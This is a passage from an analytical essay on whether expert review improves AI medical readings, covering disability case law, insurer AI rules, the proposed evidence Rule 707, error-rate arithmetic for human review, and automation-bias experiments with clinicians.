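Under an exception in *Manso-Pizarro*, the judge may make a commonsense assessment without a doctor if the medical evidence shows relatively little physical impairment. Courts still rely on this exception. A Kentucky federal court repeated it in 2025, according to Syfert's *Manso-Pizarro v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, a page that tracks later citations.

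In *Ramonita Cintron Perez v. Secretary*, the First Circuit restated that judges are not qualified to interpret raw medical data, yet it upheld the denial even though the record contained no medical evaluation of the claimant's physical capacity. According to Mass Legal Services' *Perez V. Sec'y HHS*, the impairments imposed no significant physical limits, and the judge's own observations of the claimant at the hearing carried weight because there was so little medical evidence. In an earlier case, *Evangelista*, the court declined to adopt an iron-clad rule against judges piecing together facts from several doctors' findings, according to Mass Legal Services' *First Circuit Index* (2003).

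The exception is hard to apply because a judge has to understand a finding to know that it is mild. A judge may be able to tell this about a sprained wrist. But a short run of ventricular tachycardia might be minor or serious, depending on the condition of the rest of the heart, and a layperson couldn't tell which from the ECG report.

Other courts give judges more discretion. In *Chandler v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2011), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that a judge may rely on an agency doctor's opinion even if it predates some of the records. The judge needs an updated opinion only if they think the new evidence might change the doctor's finding. The judge, a layperson, therefore decides whether a scan the doctor never saw matters, which is close to what the Seventh Circuit objected to in *Akin*. Some federal courts in Ohio have also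 held that an image is no longer raw once a radiologist has interpreted it.

### Would an AI summary of an unread scan count?

The SSA already uses a program called IMAGEN, which helps staff search claimants' medical records for relevant clinical content, according to the agency's public inventory of AI uses. Another program, Insight, checks hearing decisions for possible quality problems. Both work on text, and the agency does not describe either as reading scans or estimating what a claimant can do.

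Search software could still affect which evidence an expert reads. In *Akin*, the agency's doctors had not seen about 70 pages of records, and the dates made this obvious. If a program ranked an MRI report low and a doctor stopped before reaching it, the opinion would have the same gap, but the doctor would appear from the file to have considered everything. No one has documented this possible failure in IMAGEN.

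None of the decisions above involved AI, so we can only infer how a court would treat an AI summary of an unread scan. SSA regulations define a medical opinion as a statement from a medical source about what a person can still do. A medical source is an individual with a health care licence or certain state certifications. Software has neither, so its summary would probably not be a medical opinion, even if it described the claimant as able to lift 20 pounds.

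The reasoning in *Akin* supports the same conclusion. If the judge could not assess Akin's capacity from a written finding of "moderate to severe" narrowing, the same words from software should not have enabled the judge to do so. If software had read the scan instead, the radiologist's reading would also be missing. The answer is less certain under the Ohio courts' narrower view, because a lawyer could argue that the software had interpreted the image and so made it usable by a judge.

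The exception for mild findings might also allow an AI summary to be used without expert review. If software described a scan as showing "mild degenerative changes", a judge might decide that no doctor was needed. If that description was wrong, the case could then go ahead without the expert most likely to notice the error.

The result would probably change if one of the agency's doctors adopted the summary and added an opinion on lifting and standing, because the claim would then have a medical opinion from a licensed person. *Manso-Pizarro*, *Nguyen* and *Akin* don't require that doctor to open the scan. The doctrine requires expertise about what findings mean for work, but not the over-reading that the cardiology and sleep societies require.

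AI might help transcribe the illegible notes in *Manso-Pizarro*, which the court told the judge to make some effort to decipher. Someone, preferably a person who knows the medical terms, would have to check the transcription against the handwriting. The judge would still need an opinion on the claimant's capacity to work.

### Insurers' decisions about necessary treatment

Health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and they can use software to sort or assess the requests. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars state-regulated health plans and insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical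 history and individual circumstances. Any AI tool the insurer uses must also use information about the individual patient, not only data about groups.

The statute does not expressly require the reviewer to look at a scan or waveform. A physician who refused a request for spinal surgery after reading the radiologist's report, without opening the MRI, could probably comply. It is less clear whether the physician could rely on an AI summary of the patient's record. The reviewer must consider the clinical history, which would be incomplete if the summary left out a failed course of physiotherapy.

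Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the decision. This requirement would meet Posner's complaint about the anaesthesiologists, but like SB 1120, it directs the reviewer to the record and not to the raw data.

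In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services told Medicare Advantage plans that they may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions. A plan would break the rules if its algorithm based a decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. For example, a plan cannot end a patient's stay in a nursing facility solely because software predicted a shorter one. The agency later proposed further safeguards for AI but did not include them in its final rule of April 2025.

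The federal requirement for expert review applies only to refusals, so a plan may approve care without it. This spares patients delay, but a false finding could lead a plan to approve an operation the patient doesn't need.

A reviewer's name on a refusal is also weak evidence of a careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the criticism and said the system sped up payments to doctors. Neither SB 1120 nor the Medicare Advantage rules sets a minimum time for a review.

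### Machine output in court without an expert

Disability hearings do not have to follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, but trials in federal court do. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods that are reliably applied to the case. A cardiologist who bases an opinion on an AI reading has to meet this standard.

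The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) sees a gap in the rules when a party offers AI output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program but knows nothing about its reliability. The committee therefore published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. It would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's medical example, an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

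The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. An ECG machine's printed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation would probably not have been exempt. A pulse oximeter is harder to classify because it gives a single number, as a thermometer does, but its accuracy can vary with skin tone.

Many of the objections concerned scope. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. According to Proskauer, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried about the rule's effect on surveillance footage and location data that courts routinely admit. Others thought the rule too narrow because it would not help when a party denies having used AI. Some also worried that a litigant with little money might be unable to hire an expert on a complex system.

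Critics also disagreed about whether anyone would offer such technical evidence without an expert. A witness's statement in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) called this improbable. The Department of Justice considered the need for the proposal speculative and cast the only vote against publishing it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already offer such evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

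The Washington Legal Foundation also argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that courts can already admit AI evidence without a human expert, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Her answer seems right, because the proposal would have added a test without removing any. But a formal route might still make lawyers more willing to offer such evidence.

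In May 2026 the committee produced a new draft that covers only "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The draft has no separate exemption for simple instruments, and the narrower definition may make one unnecessary. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

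The committee's explanatory note tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether the developers validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether anyone independent has evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the output, although an expert could persuade the court to admit it by describing the training and showing a low error rate.

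These requirements concern the system more than the patient. An engineer might be able to explain how a program detects tumours without being able to read the scan in dispute. The draft does require a reliable application to the facts of the case, and a judge could decide that only a radiologist can show this, but the draft does not expressly require one. A low average error rate cannot show whether the software was wrong about a particular scan.

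Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes a different solution in a forthcoming article (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*). Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing hearsay framework to decide which to admit. The committee had set the hearsay rule aside because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine software. Under Bellin's approach, a nurse could not simply tell a jury that a chatbot had found a fracture on an X-ray, unless an exception applied.

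Rule 707 is not in force, and its prospects had worsened by late 2026. In May, the committee decided not to seek public comment on the new draft until it had consulted technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at the committee's meeting on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were moving closer to shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

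## When a second look lowers the error rate

An expert who reviews an AI reading can correct the software's mistakes, but can also change a correct reading to a wrong one. Whether review lowers the number of errors depends on how many mistakes the software made, how often the reviewer corrects them, and how often the reviewer changes correct readings to wrong ones. Rules that call for expert review are based on the assumption that it makes readings more reliable.

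### Corrections and wrong overrides

Suppose AI software answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a recording contains atrial fibrillation. It gives the wrong answer with probability e. When it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability d. When it is right, the reviewer wrongly overrides it with probability f. The errors after review are the ones that the reviewer left in place plus the ones that the reviewer added:

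final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review lowers the error rate only if the share of readings that the reviewer corrects, ed, is greater than the share that the reviewer changes from right to wrong, (1 − e)f.

A reviewer who corrects 60% of an AI's errors and overrides 2% of its correct readings can lower or raise the error rate, depending on how often the AI is wrong. An AI with an error rate of 5% makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 readings. The reviewer corrects 300 of them but spoils 190 of the 9,500 correct readings, which leaves 390 errors, or 3.9%. An AI with an error rate of 1% makes 100 mistakes. The same reviewer corrects 60 and spoils 198 correct readings, so the error rate rises to about 2.4%. This reviewer lowers the error rate only when the AI's own rate is above about 3.2%.

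The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the better AI leaves fewer mistakes to fix and more correct readings to spoil. As the AI improves, the final error rate approaches f and goes no lower. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used the same equation for cancers missed on mammograms. They pointed out that unless the readers also change, better software cannot lower the miss rate below the rate at which readers miss cancers the software has marked.

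Some analyses assume that the reviewer is always right. One is *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which covers how to choose the cases that software should pass to a person. In the formula, d is then 1 and f is 0, so review removes every error. The paper calls this a deliberate simplification and leaves imperfect reviewers to future work.

Outside medicine, an AI checker in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reviewed decisions about planning workflows, fixing 38 errors but making 39 correct decisions wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts disagreed with 44% of the errors planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and with 10% of its correct ratings. Overturning every rating they disagreed with would have lowered the error rate only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. Physicians who oversaw a conversational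 diagnostic system in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) did not reliably improve its diagnoses.

The formula also assumes that reversing a wrong answer makes it right. That holds for a yes-or-no reading, but a treatment plan can be wrong in many ways. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems detailed corrections after their first error in a hospital case. The corrections resolved 73.6% of those errors, but new, potentially unsafe elements then appeared in 30.2% of the corrected cases. This also happened in 19.7% of cases when the systems were simply told to reconsider, so the corrections may not have caused all of the new problems.

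### The reviewer's time

A reviewer with less time per case is likely to catch fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes what happens when AI output outgrows the hours available for review. The damage comes from errors the institution doesn't find and so can't respond to. In the example with 500 mistakes, a reviewer who corrects 60% fixes 300 and leaves 200. If overwork halves the correction rate, the reviewer fixes 150 and leaves 350. A manager who sees only the number of corrections might conclude that the AI had improved.

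Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates when checking is worth the time, assuming that the checker never introduces errors into correct work. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to repair, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking then saves time if the AI is wrong in more than about 0.85% of cases. If a missed error wasted 100 hours, the threshold would fall to about 0.08%, so even a very accurate AI may need checking where mistakes are serious.

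Lijo also considers a checker who believes the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true value. If the true rate is above about 8.5%, this checker saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A study that timed only the review would not detect this loss.

### Missed disease and false alarms

The formula weights every error equally, but missing a dangerous heart rhythm usually does more harm than a false alarm that a second test can rule out. The table covers 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have a disease. In each row, of the readings the reviewer sees, they correct 60% of the wrong ones and make 2% of the correct ones wrong.

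| AI and arrangement | Missed disease, before and after review | False alarms, before and after | All errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% error rate, expert reviews every case | 60 → 33 | 40 → 205 | 100 → 238 |
| 5% error rate, AI set to miss very little, expert reviews every case | 10 → 14 | 490 → 376 | 500 → 390 |
| 1% error rate, expert reviews only flagged cases | 60 → 69 | 40 → 16 | 100 → 85 |

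In the first row, review more than doubles the number of errors but prevents about 27 misses. It does more good than harm if one miss is worse than about six false alarms. In the second row, review of the 5% AI removes 110 errors overall but adds about four misses, because the reviewer dismisses some of the disease that the AI found. If a miss is worse than about 30 false alarms, the patients would have been better off without the review.

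Review by exception, in the third row, also lowers the total number of errors. But the reviewer sees only the AI's alerts, so they can't catch its misses, and they add a miss each time they dismiss a true alert. In this case, the review does more harm than good if a miss is worse than about three false alarms.

Screening software can make far more false positives than false negatives. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography studies, includes one in which the software had 41,909 false positives and 105 false negatives among 114,421 examinations, at a threshold chosen to miss few cancers. The combined error rate is about 37%, and it would hardly change if the software missed twice as many cancers.

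Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that the weights given to misses and false alarms depend on the purpose of the test. No formula can supply them. Finding every case takes priority in screening, while a test that confirms an existing suspicion may need a different balance, for example if the next step is chemotherapy. A service that wants to know whether its reviewers help should therefore measure their effect on misses and false alarms separately.

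### Reviewing a summary without its source

A reviewer who has only an AI summary may doubt an invented finding because it doesn't fit the rest of the summary, but there may be no sign that a real finding was left out.

Suppose the AI is again wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, and half of its 500 errors are omissions that the reviewer cannot see. The reviewer corrects 60% of the 250 visible errors, which leaves 100. All 250 omissions remain, and the reviewer introduces errors into 190 correct summaries, as before. The total is 540 errors, or 5.4%, compared with 5% without review.

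The result depends on the share of omissions and the rate of wrong overrides. With the other numbers unchanged, review does harm once omissions make up more than about 37% of the errors. Even if half of the errors are omissions, review helps if the reviewer spoils fewer than about 1.6% of the correct summaries. A rate that low is quite possible, because a reviewer who cannot see the scan has less reason to disagree with the text. The example also assumes that nobody can guess what is missing, but a doctor who knows that the patient fainted may notice that the summary never mentions heart rhythm.

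But even a reviewer who corrected every error visible in the text and introduced no new ones would still miss the omissions, which leave an error rate of 2.5%. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of review workloads, allows for a similar error component that no amount of review time removes. Opening the recording can reveal the omissions, and if the reviewer then corrects 60% of them too, the final error rate falls back to 3.9%.

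Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found the same weakness in AI reviewers of psychology papers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the study cannot show whether these reviewers would have improved the papers overall.

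### Errors that the AI and the reviewer share

The correction rate d can be much lower than the reviewer's general accuracy, because it counts only cases that the AI got wrong, which may be difficult for people as well. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the AI in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71%. This clinician is right in 90.5% of all cases, but only 80% of those the AI gets wrong.

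When the software and the reader find the same cancers difficult, improving the software on those cancers can reduce missed cancers more than improving it on easy ones. In an example from Strigini and colleagues, 90% of cancers are easy to find and 10% are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones, and a reader using it misses 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses of easy cancers by a factor of ten lowers the reader's figure only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers even when the software doesn't mark them. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, although they are much rarer.

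Evidence from mammography suggests that the cancers AI misses and those radiologists miss overlap only partly. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had both overlooked at an earlier screening. The models found 83% and 80% of these, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers classed as truly screen-detected. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the AI and the human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. The study excluded cancers that both had missed, so it cannot show how large the overlap is.

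A clinician or an AI that sees the other's answer first can adopt its errors. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. They recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's, and that an independent second clinician settle disagreements. These steps do not catch errors when the clinician and the AI give the same wrong answer.

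Measuring how often an AI and clinicians are wrong on the same cases requires a large audit. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting an AI if this happens more than 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, an AI and clinicians with unrelated errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

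To count a wrong override, someone has to decide which reading was right, and qualified people may disagree. Gitau gives the example of myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, which doctors diagnose partly by whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of a sample. Experienced specialists can disagree about whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell. If an AI's developers settle such cases by majority vote, the label doesn't show that the experts disagreed, and an AI reading that matches the minority view is then counted as an error.

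Disagreement between experts matters most when error rates are low. According to *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, earlier studies found that radiologists disagreed on 1–3% of chest X-rays when the mix of cases was similar to daily practice. An AI error rate of 1%, measured against one radiologist, is therefore no larger than the disagreement two radiologists might have.

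Some of the reviewer's 2% of wrong overrides may also be defensible readings. If half of them were, f would fall to 1%, and the AI with a 1% error rate would have a 1.4% error rate after review. Review would still raise the error rate, but by much less than in the first calculation.

A later biopsy can settle some disputes. Without one, an audit can report how often its experts disagreed and whether the conclusion changes if the disputed cases are decided the other way. Chen and colleagues had three annotators with clinical backgrounds score each sampled decision, and senior physicians settled the cases with the most disagreement. The annotators knew the final diagnosis, so they were instructed to judge each decision only on the evidence available at the time. Without such a rule, an expert who knows that a patient had cancer may think a shadow on an earlier scan was more obvious than it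 was.

### Sampling the recordings that nobody examined

In review by exception, the recordings that no expert reads are missing data, and counting them as normal assumes what a check would have to establish. A service should report them as unread, separately from recordings that an expert found normal. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime surveys. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare there, but if only 10% of residents answer the survey, the same report from all of them is much weaker evidence.

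A service can learn about the recordings no expert has read by having an expert read a random sample of them in full. For example, if the software cleared 100,000 such recordings, the expert might read 300. The sample must be random because the cleanest or most convenient recordings may contain fewer errors than the rest. The service can deliberately oversample noisy recordings if it weights the results to match their true share, as Chen and colleagues did with their sample of AI decisions. Recordings that never reached the software need a separate sample, because the software's error rate doesn't apply to them.

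If the expert finds no error in the 300 recordings, the true error rate may still be about 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain the rule of three to surgeons who report no complications. Under this rule, when an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. If 1% of the recordings contained an error, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So finding no errors in the audit is compatible with up to about 1,000 wrong readings among the 100,000. Lowering that limit to 100 would require auditing about 3,000 recordings and finding no errors.

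The true error rate is probably below the pessimistic 1% limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits as estimates can lead to poor decisions later, and recommends including other knowledge about the risk. Without that knowledge, the estimate depends on the starting assumption. If every possible error rate seems equally likely before the audit, the average estimate afterwards is about 330 wrong readings in 100,000. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 170.

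The limit can also be too low, because auditors miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harm. If the auditor catches only 60% of the errors in the recordings they read, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with as many as 1,700 or so wrong readings, rather than 1,000. Unreadable recordings should not be counted as clean. If 50 of the 300 are too noisy to read, the limit for the readable ones rises to 1.2%, and the audit gives no error rate for the noisy ones.

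Experts who check only the flagged cases cannot find the software's misses, which are all among the unflagged ones. Suppose they confirm atrial fibrillation in 2,000 flagged recordings and check no others. They know of no misses, so the software's sensitivity appears to be 100%. If 1,000 of the 100,000 unflagged recordings also contain atrial fibrillation, the true sensitivity is 67%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this partial verification bias.

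Statisticians can correct for verification bias by applying the results from the checked negative cases to the unchecked ones, a method credited to Begg and Greenes in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. The correction needs at least one checked negative case, and it works poorly when a study finds few misses, according to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. In the example, the estimated sensitivity is 100% if none of the 300 audited recordings shows atrial fibrillation, but 86% if one does.

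Even with better flagging, reviewers still need to look at unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of US food-assistance payments and found that even an AI that flagged every error it could detect missed other kinds of error. When the AI flagged only 60% of the detectable errors, reviewing its flags alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised that number to 25.

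## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI mistakes

To measure how often reviewers correct AI errors, researchers give clinicians cases with known answers and include wrong AI advice in some of them. If clinicians do worse with wrong advice than with no advice, the advice misled them. Studies that compare wrong advice only with correct advice tend to report larger effects, because part of the gap may come from losing the help that correct advice provides.

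### From ECG printouts to mammograms

In 2003, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti published *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, in which 30 internal medicine residents interpreted ECGs with and without the computer's reading. Overall, residents identified 55.4% of findings correctly with the reading and 48.9% without it. When the computer was wrong, their accuracy was 48.3% with the reading and 56.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on the specific mistake was clearer. Residents gave the computer's wrong finding 67.7% of the time when they could see it and 34.6% of the time when they couldn't, so about half of the agreement would probably have happened anyway.

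A later ECG experiment, *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), had a similar result. Computer suggestions improved accuracy on average, but a single wrong suggestion reduced it substantially.

In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled early experiments in health care and calculated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if doctors got 30% of decisions wrong on their own, wrong advice would bring the rate to about 38%. They also cite a study in which clinicians gave up a correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases. Later papers often credit the 26% figure to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which repeated it.

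*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) tested 120 medical students in their final two years on nine prescribing scenarios, with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. When the software failed to warn of a prescribing error, the share of students who missed the error was about 25 to 33 percentage points higher than without software. When it gave a false warning, 52% to 66% of students wrongly acted on it. Interruptions and more complex scenarios made no measurable difference.

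*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) was the first large comparison of readers with different levels of experience. In the study, 27 radiologists, in three groups by experience, assigned each mammogram to a category of suspicion. The suggestions they saw came from what *Black Box Warning* calls a "purported AI program", so the researchers could choose which ones were wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

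These falls are large, but the radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion. Some of them would have chosen the wrong category for some of the 12 mammograms anyway, as the residents in the ECG study did. The comparison between the groups is more informative because all of them saw the same wrong suggestions.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the tissue sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25% tumour cells. If a sample has too few and the pathologist overestimates the share, the test may miss a mutation that should guide treatment.

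Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave this task to 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. Each estimated the share in 20 images without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers did not plant any errors. The images came from three collections, and the AI, which was trained on only one of them, often detected cells wrongly in the other two.

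The AI improved the estimates on average. Without the countdown, the mean distance from the true share fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But the AI's advice introduced slightly more errors than it corrected on the practical question of whether a sample reached 25%. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, a participant who had been on the right side of that threshold followed the advice to the wrong side, and in 29 the advice moved a participant from the wrong side to the right one.

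Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with rates of 6 to 11% in earlier medical studies. The denominator includes assessments in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start, so the rate must be higher among cases where wrong advice could have led a participant to abandon a correct answer. But pathologists who estimate the same image twice sometimes give different answers even without AI. The study had no group that repeated the task unaided, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

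The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the participant's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. If a pathologist first correctly estimates a share of 20% and the AI then shows 40%, these weights give a final estimate of about 29%, leaving out the model's constant term. That estimate would wrongly pass the sample for sequencing.

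Moving halfway towards advice can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates of similar quality is usually better than either. Rosbach and colleagues cite a weight of about 50% as rational for good advice. But participants also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though not as far.

Time pressure made the anchoring stronger. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the participant's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Participants abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice 19 times in each condition, but their new answers were less accurate under the countdown, off by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance because there were so few cases. Clinical time pressure also tends to come from the number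 of waiting cases, which a countdown reproduces only in part.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. There were four experience groups, from less than five years to more than 15. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), reliance fell by 0.06 from each group to the next, or about 0.18 between the least and most experienced.

### Withholding answers that are likely to be wrong

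Software could withhold its least certain advice to reduce the risk that clinicians follow wrong advice. Wang, Ding and colleagues tried this in a 2023 study of 40 clinicians checking knee MRI scans for torn ligaments. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and that the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Those mistakes made up fewer than 2% of all readings, much less than the gain of 9.2 percentage points. The researchers then adjusted the model to reduce the chances of it misleading clinicians.

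Simulations of the benefit of withholding AI answers usually assume that a clinician who gets no answer will decide as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians, nearly all in hospital medicine. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath that can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several at once. For each patient, the clinician saw the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

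Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions. In three of the six cases, the researchers had marked at least one score as potentially harmful. One group of clinicians saw these scores. For the other group, each was replaced by a message that the model deferred to them on that condition. The table shows the treatment decisions for the conditions with a potentially harmful score.

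| Condition | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores brought unneeded treatment back to about its level without AI but did not reduce missed treatment, which stayed about 11 percentage points higher than without AI. For these conditions, withholding a wrong score was better than showing it, but having no AI was at least as good as either. Undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure, so the accuracy figures may understate the harm from the remaining misses.

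The clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. They had ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have remembered this while treating a patient. Another explanation from Jabbour and colleagues is that the conditions with scores on the screen came to mind more easily, and the clinicians gave less thought to the one without a score. Either way, the error is similar to a doctor taking the absence of an alert as evidence of a normal heart.

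The 55% is probably close to the best that withholding could achieve with these clinicians and messages. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose what to withhold, so the system withheld every wrong score and only a few correct ones. A real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty and would still show wrong scores it was confident in. The main analysis compares each arrangement only with the cases without AI, so it doesn't test whether the five-point advantage of withholding over showing wrong scores is significant. Tiredness or practice could also have affected the later cases, because the cases without AI always came first.

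Results differed between groups of clinicians, although Jabbour and colleagues had too few participants to test these differences. Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. When the wrong scores were hidden, clinicians who had used decision-support software before regained all of their lost accuracy. Their rate of missed treatments was 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among clinicians who had not used such software. Experience with the software may teach people what a missing score means, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and either could explain the result.

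### Faulty advice and faulty drafts from language models

A language model gives advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, which may make a mistake harder to notice than a wrong number. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice with deliberate mistakes in three of the six cases.

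The physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The advice contained a mistake in only half of the second group's cases, so if scores in the other half were unaffected, the gap in the faulty cases was roughly 23 to 28 points.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites this kind of result as a clear demonstration of automation bias. The physicians given faulty advice did leave some of it uncorrected. But both groups used AI, so the trial cannot show how much of the gap came from bad advice misleading physicians and how much from the loss of good advice. The distinction matters to a hospital deciding whether to introduce such a tool, because its doctors currently get neither kind of advice.

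*Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that is closer to the work of a reviewer who signs off on text. Twenty primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages, starting from drafts they believed AI had written. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. The doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

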